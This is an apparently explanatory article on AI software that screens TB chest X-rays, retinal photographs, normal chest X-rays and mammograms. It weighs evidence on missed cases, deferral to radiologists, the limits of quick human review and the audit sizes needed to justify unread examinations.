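The software was less accurate for people with HIV, those over 55, those who had had TB before and those without symptoms. It may also have missed more cases than the data show, because two of the five studies that supplied the data took sputum only from people who had symptoms or an X-ray that a reader or the software considered abnormal. Those studies would not have counted symptom-free TB that both the reader and the software had overlooked. However, at the lowest threshold, the software flagged all 44 people who were probably infectious.

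Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme has used software to sort photographs of the retina for more than a decade. People whose photographs are clear and show no disease can get a result without a human grader, and trained graders examine the rest. Repeat screening provides a different safeguard here. Everyone is due to return for another photograph, and because the disease usually develops slowly, the next screen will often reveal a missed case before it damages the person's sight. Raghu and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest that software can identify a group of photographs that it can safely grade alone. A stronger test of routine use would be to count the people who develop sight-threatening disease soon after an automated all-clear.

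Ordinary chest X-rays are a harder case because a "normal" report has to exclude many diseases instead of one, and a hospital patient usually has no repeat X-ray booked that would reveal a miss. Oxipit's software handles only X-rays that look healthy and leaves the others to radiologists. Perrone reports that some European hospitals had backlogs lasting months, which explains the demand, but he gives no miss rate for the software. A hospital could estimate an upper limit on that rate by auditing the X-rays the software cleared. If it found no important misses in 3,000 of them, the rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000.

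In breast screening, the AITIC trial and the modelling in PRAIM suggest that programmes would miss few of the cancers they now detect if nobody read the examinations with the lowest AI scores.

### Whether a clinician should see every case

Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Perrone that a radiologist must make the final diagnosis in every case, and that a cancer missed by an algorithm would badly damage trust in the caregiver. RSNA reports Verboom as saying that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, although they generally view AI favourably.

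Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that if a tool found 95% of lung nodules and radiologists found 90%, he would still expect radiologists to find some of the 5% that the tool missed, because people and software make different mistakes. The best measured support for this comes from ScreenTrustCAD, where radiologists who had not seen the AI result found some of the cancers it had missed, but this also led to many unnecessary recalls.

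That evidence supports a full, independent reading. Critics of universal review mostly object to a weaker kind, in which a busy person who has already seen the AI's answer quickly checks it. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, compares AI assistance to a passenger who offers to help you drive and then points out everything on the road. He would rather the passenger took the wheel, though he thinks only an extremely accurate algorithm would let radiologists step away.

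Dvijotham and colleagues found that all five commercial TB products outperformed the radiologists in Dhaka. For the best two, they found almost no way to improve results by deferring to radiologists based on the AI's score, even when they gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by letting it learn from the test cases. Deferral helped the other three products, but radiologists would have had to read at least five X-rays, and about 16 for one product, to spare one person an unnecessary test. Radiologists might have added more by noticing other lung diseases, which the study did not count.

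Weak review can also do harm if people overestimate it. Suppose a hospital chooses between an AI with 80% sensitivity plus a reviewer and an AI with 90% sensitivity and no reviewer. If the hospital believes the reviewer will catch 71% of the cancers the AI misses, the first option looks better, at 94% sensitivity. If the reviewer actually catches only 39%, that option finds 88% of cancers, so the hospital has paid for hundreds of hours of reading and detects fewer cancers than it would with the second option.

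The case for universal review is much weaker where there are no radiologists. A TB programme that required a radiologist it could not hire would screen nobody and miss the 59 cases per 10,000 that software and a sputum test could find. Giving everyone the sputum test would find slightly more, but at a higher cost per case. Sweden has few breast radiologists but enough to read every mammogram at least once, so Lång's position has a much smaller downside there.

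Even programmes that have readers would find it hard to prove that they can do without them. If a programme of 100,000 women stopped reading the lowest-scoring 60% of examinations, it would save about 267 hours, based on the 16 seconds that PRAIM's radiologists typically spent on each. It could use 50 of those hours to audit 3,000 of the unread examinations, spending a careful minute on each. If the audit found no cancer, there could still be up to 60 visible cancers among the 60,000 unread examinations. Lowering that limit to ten would require auditing 18,000 examinations without finding a cancer, which would take 300 hours, more than the programme had saved.
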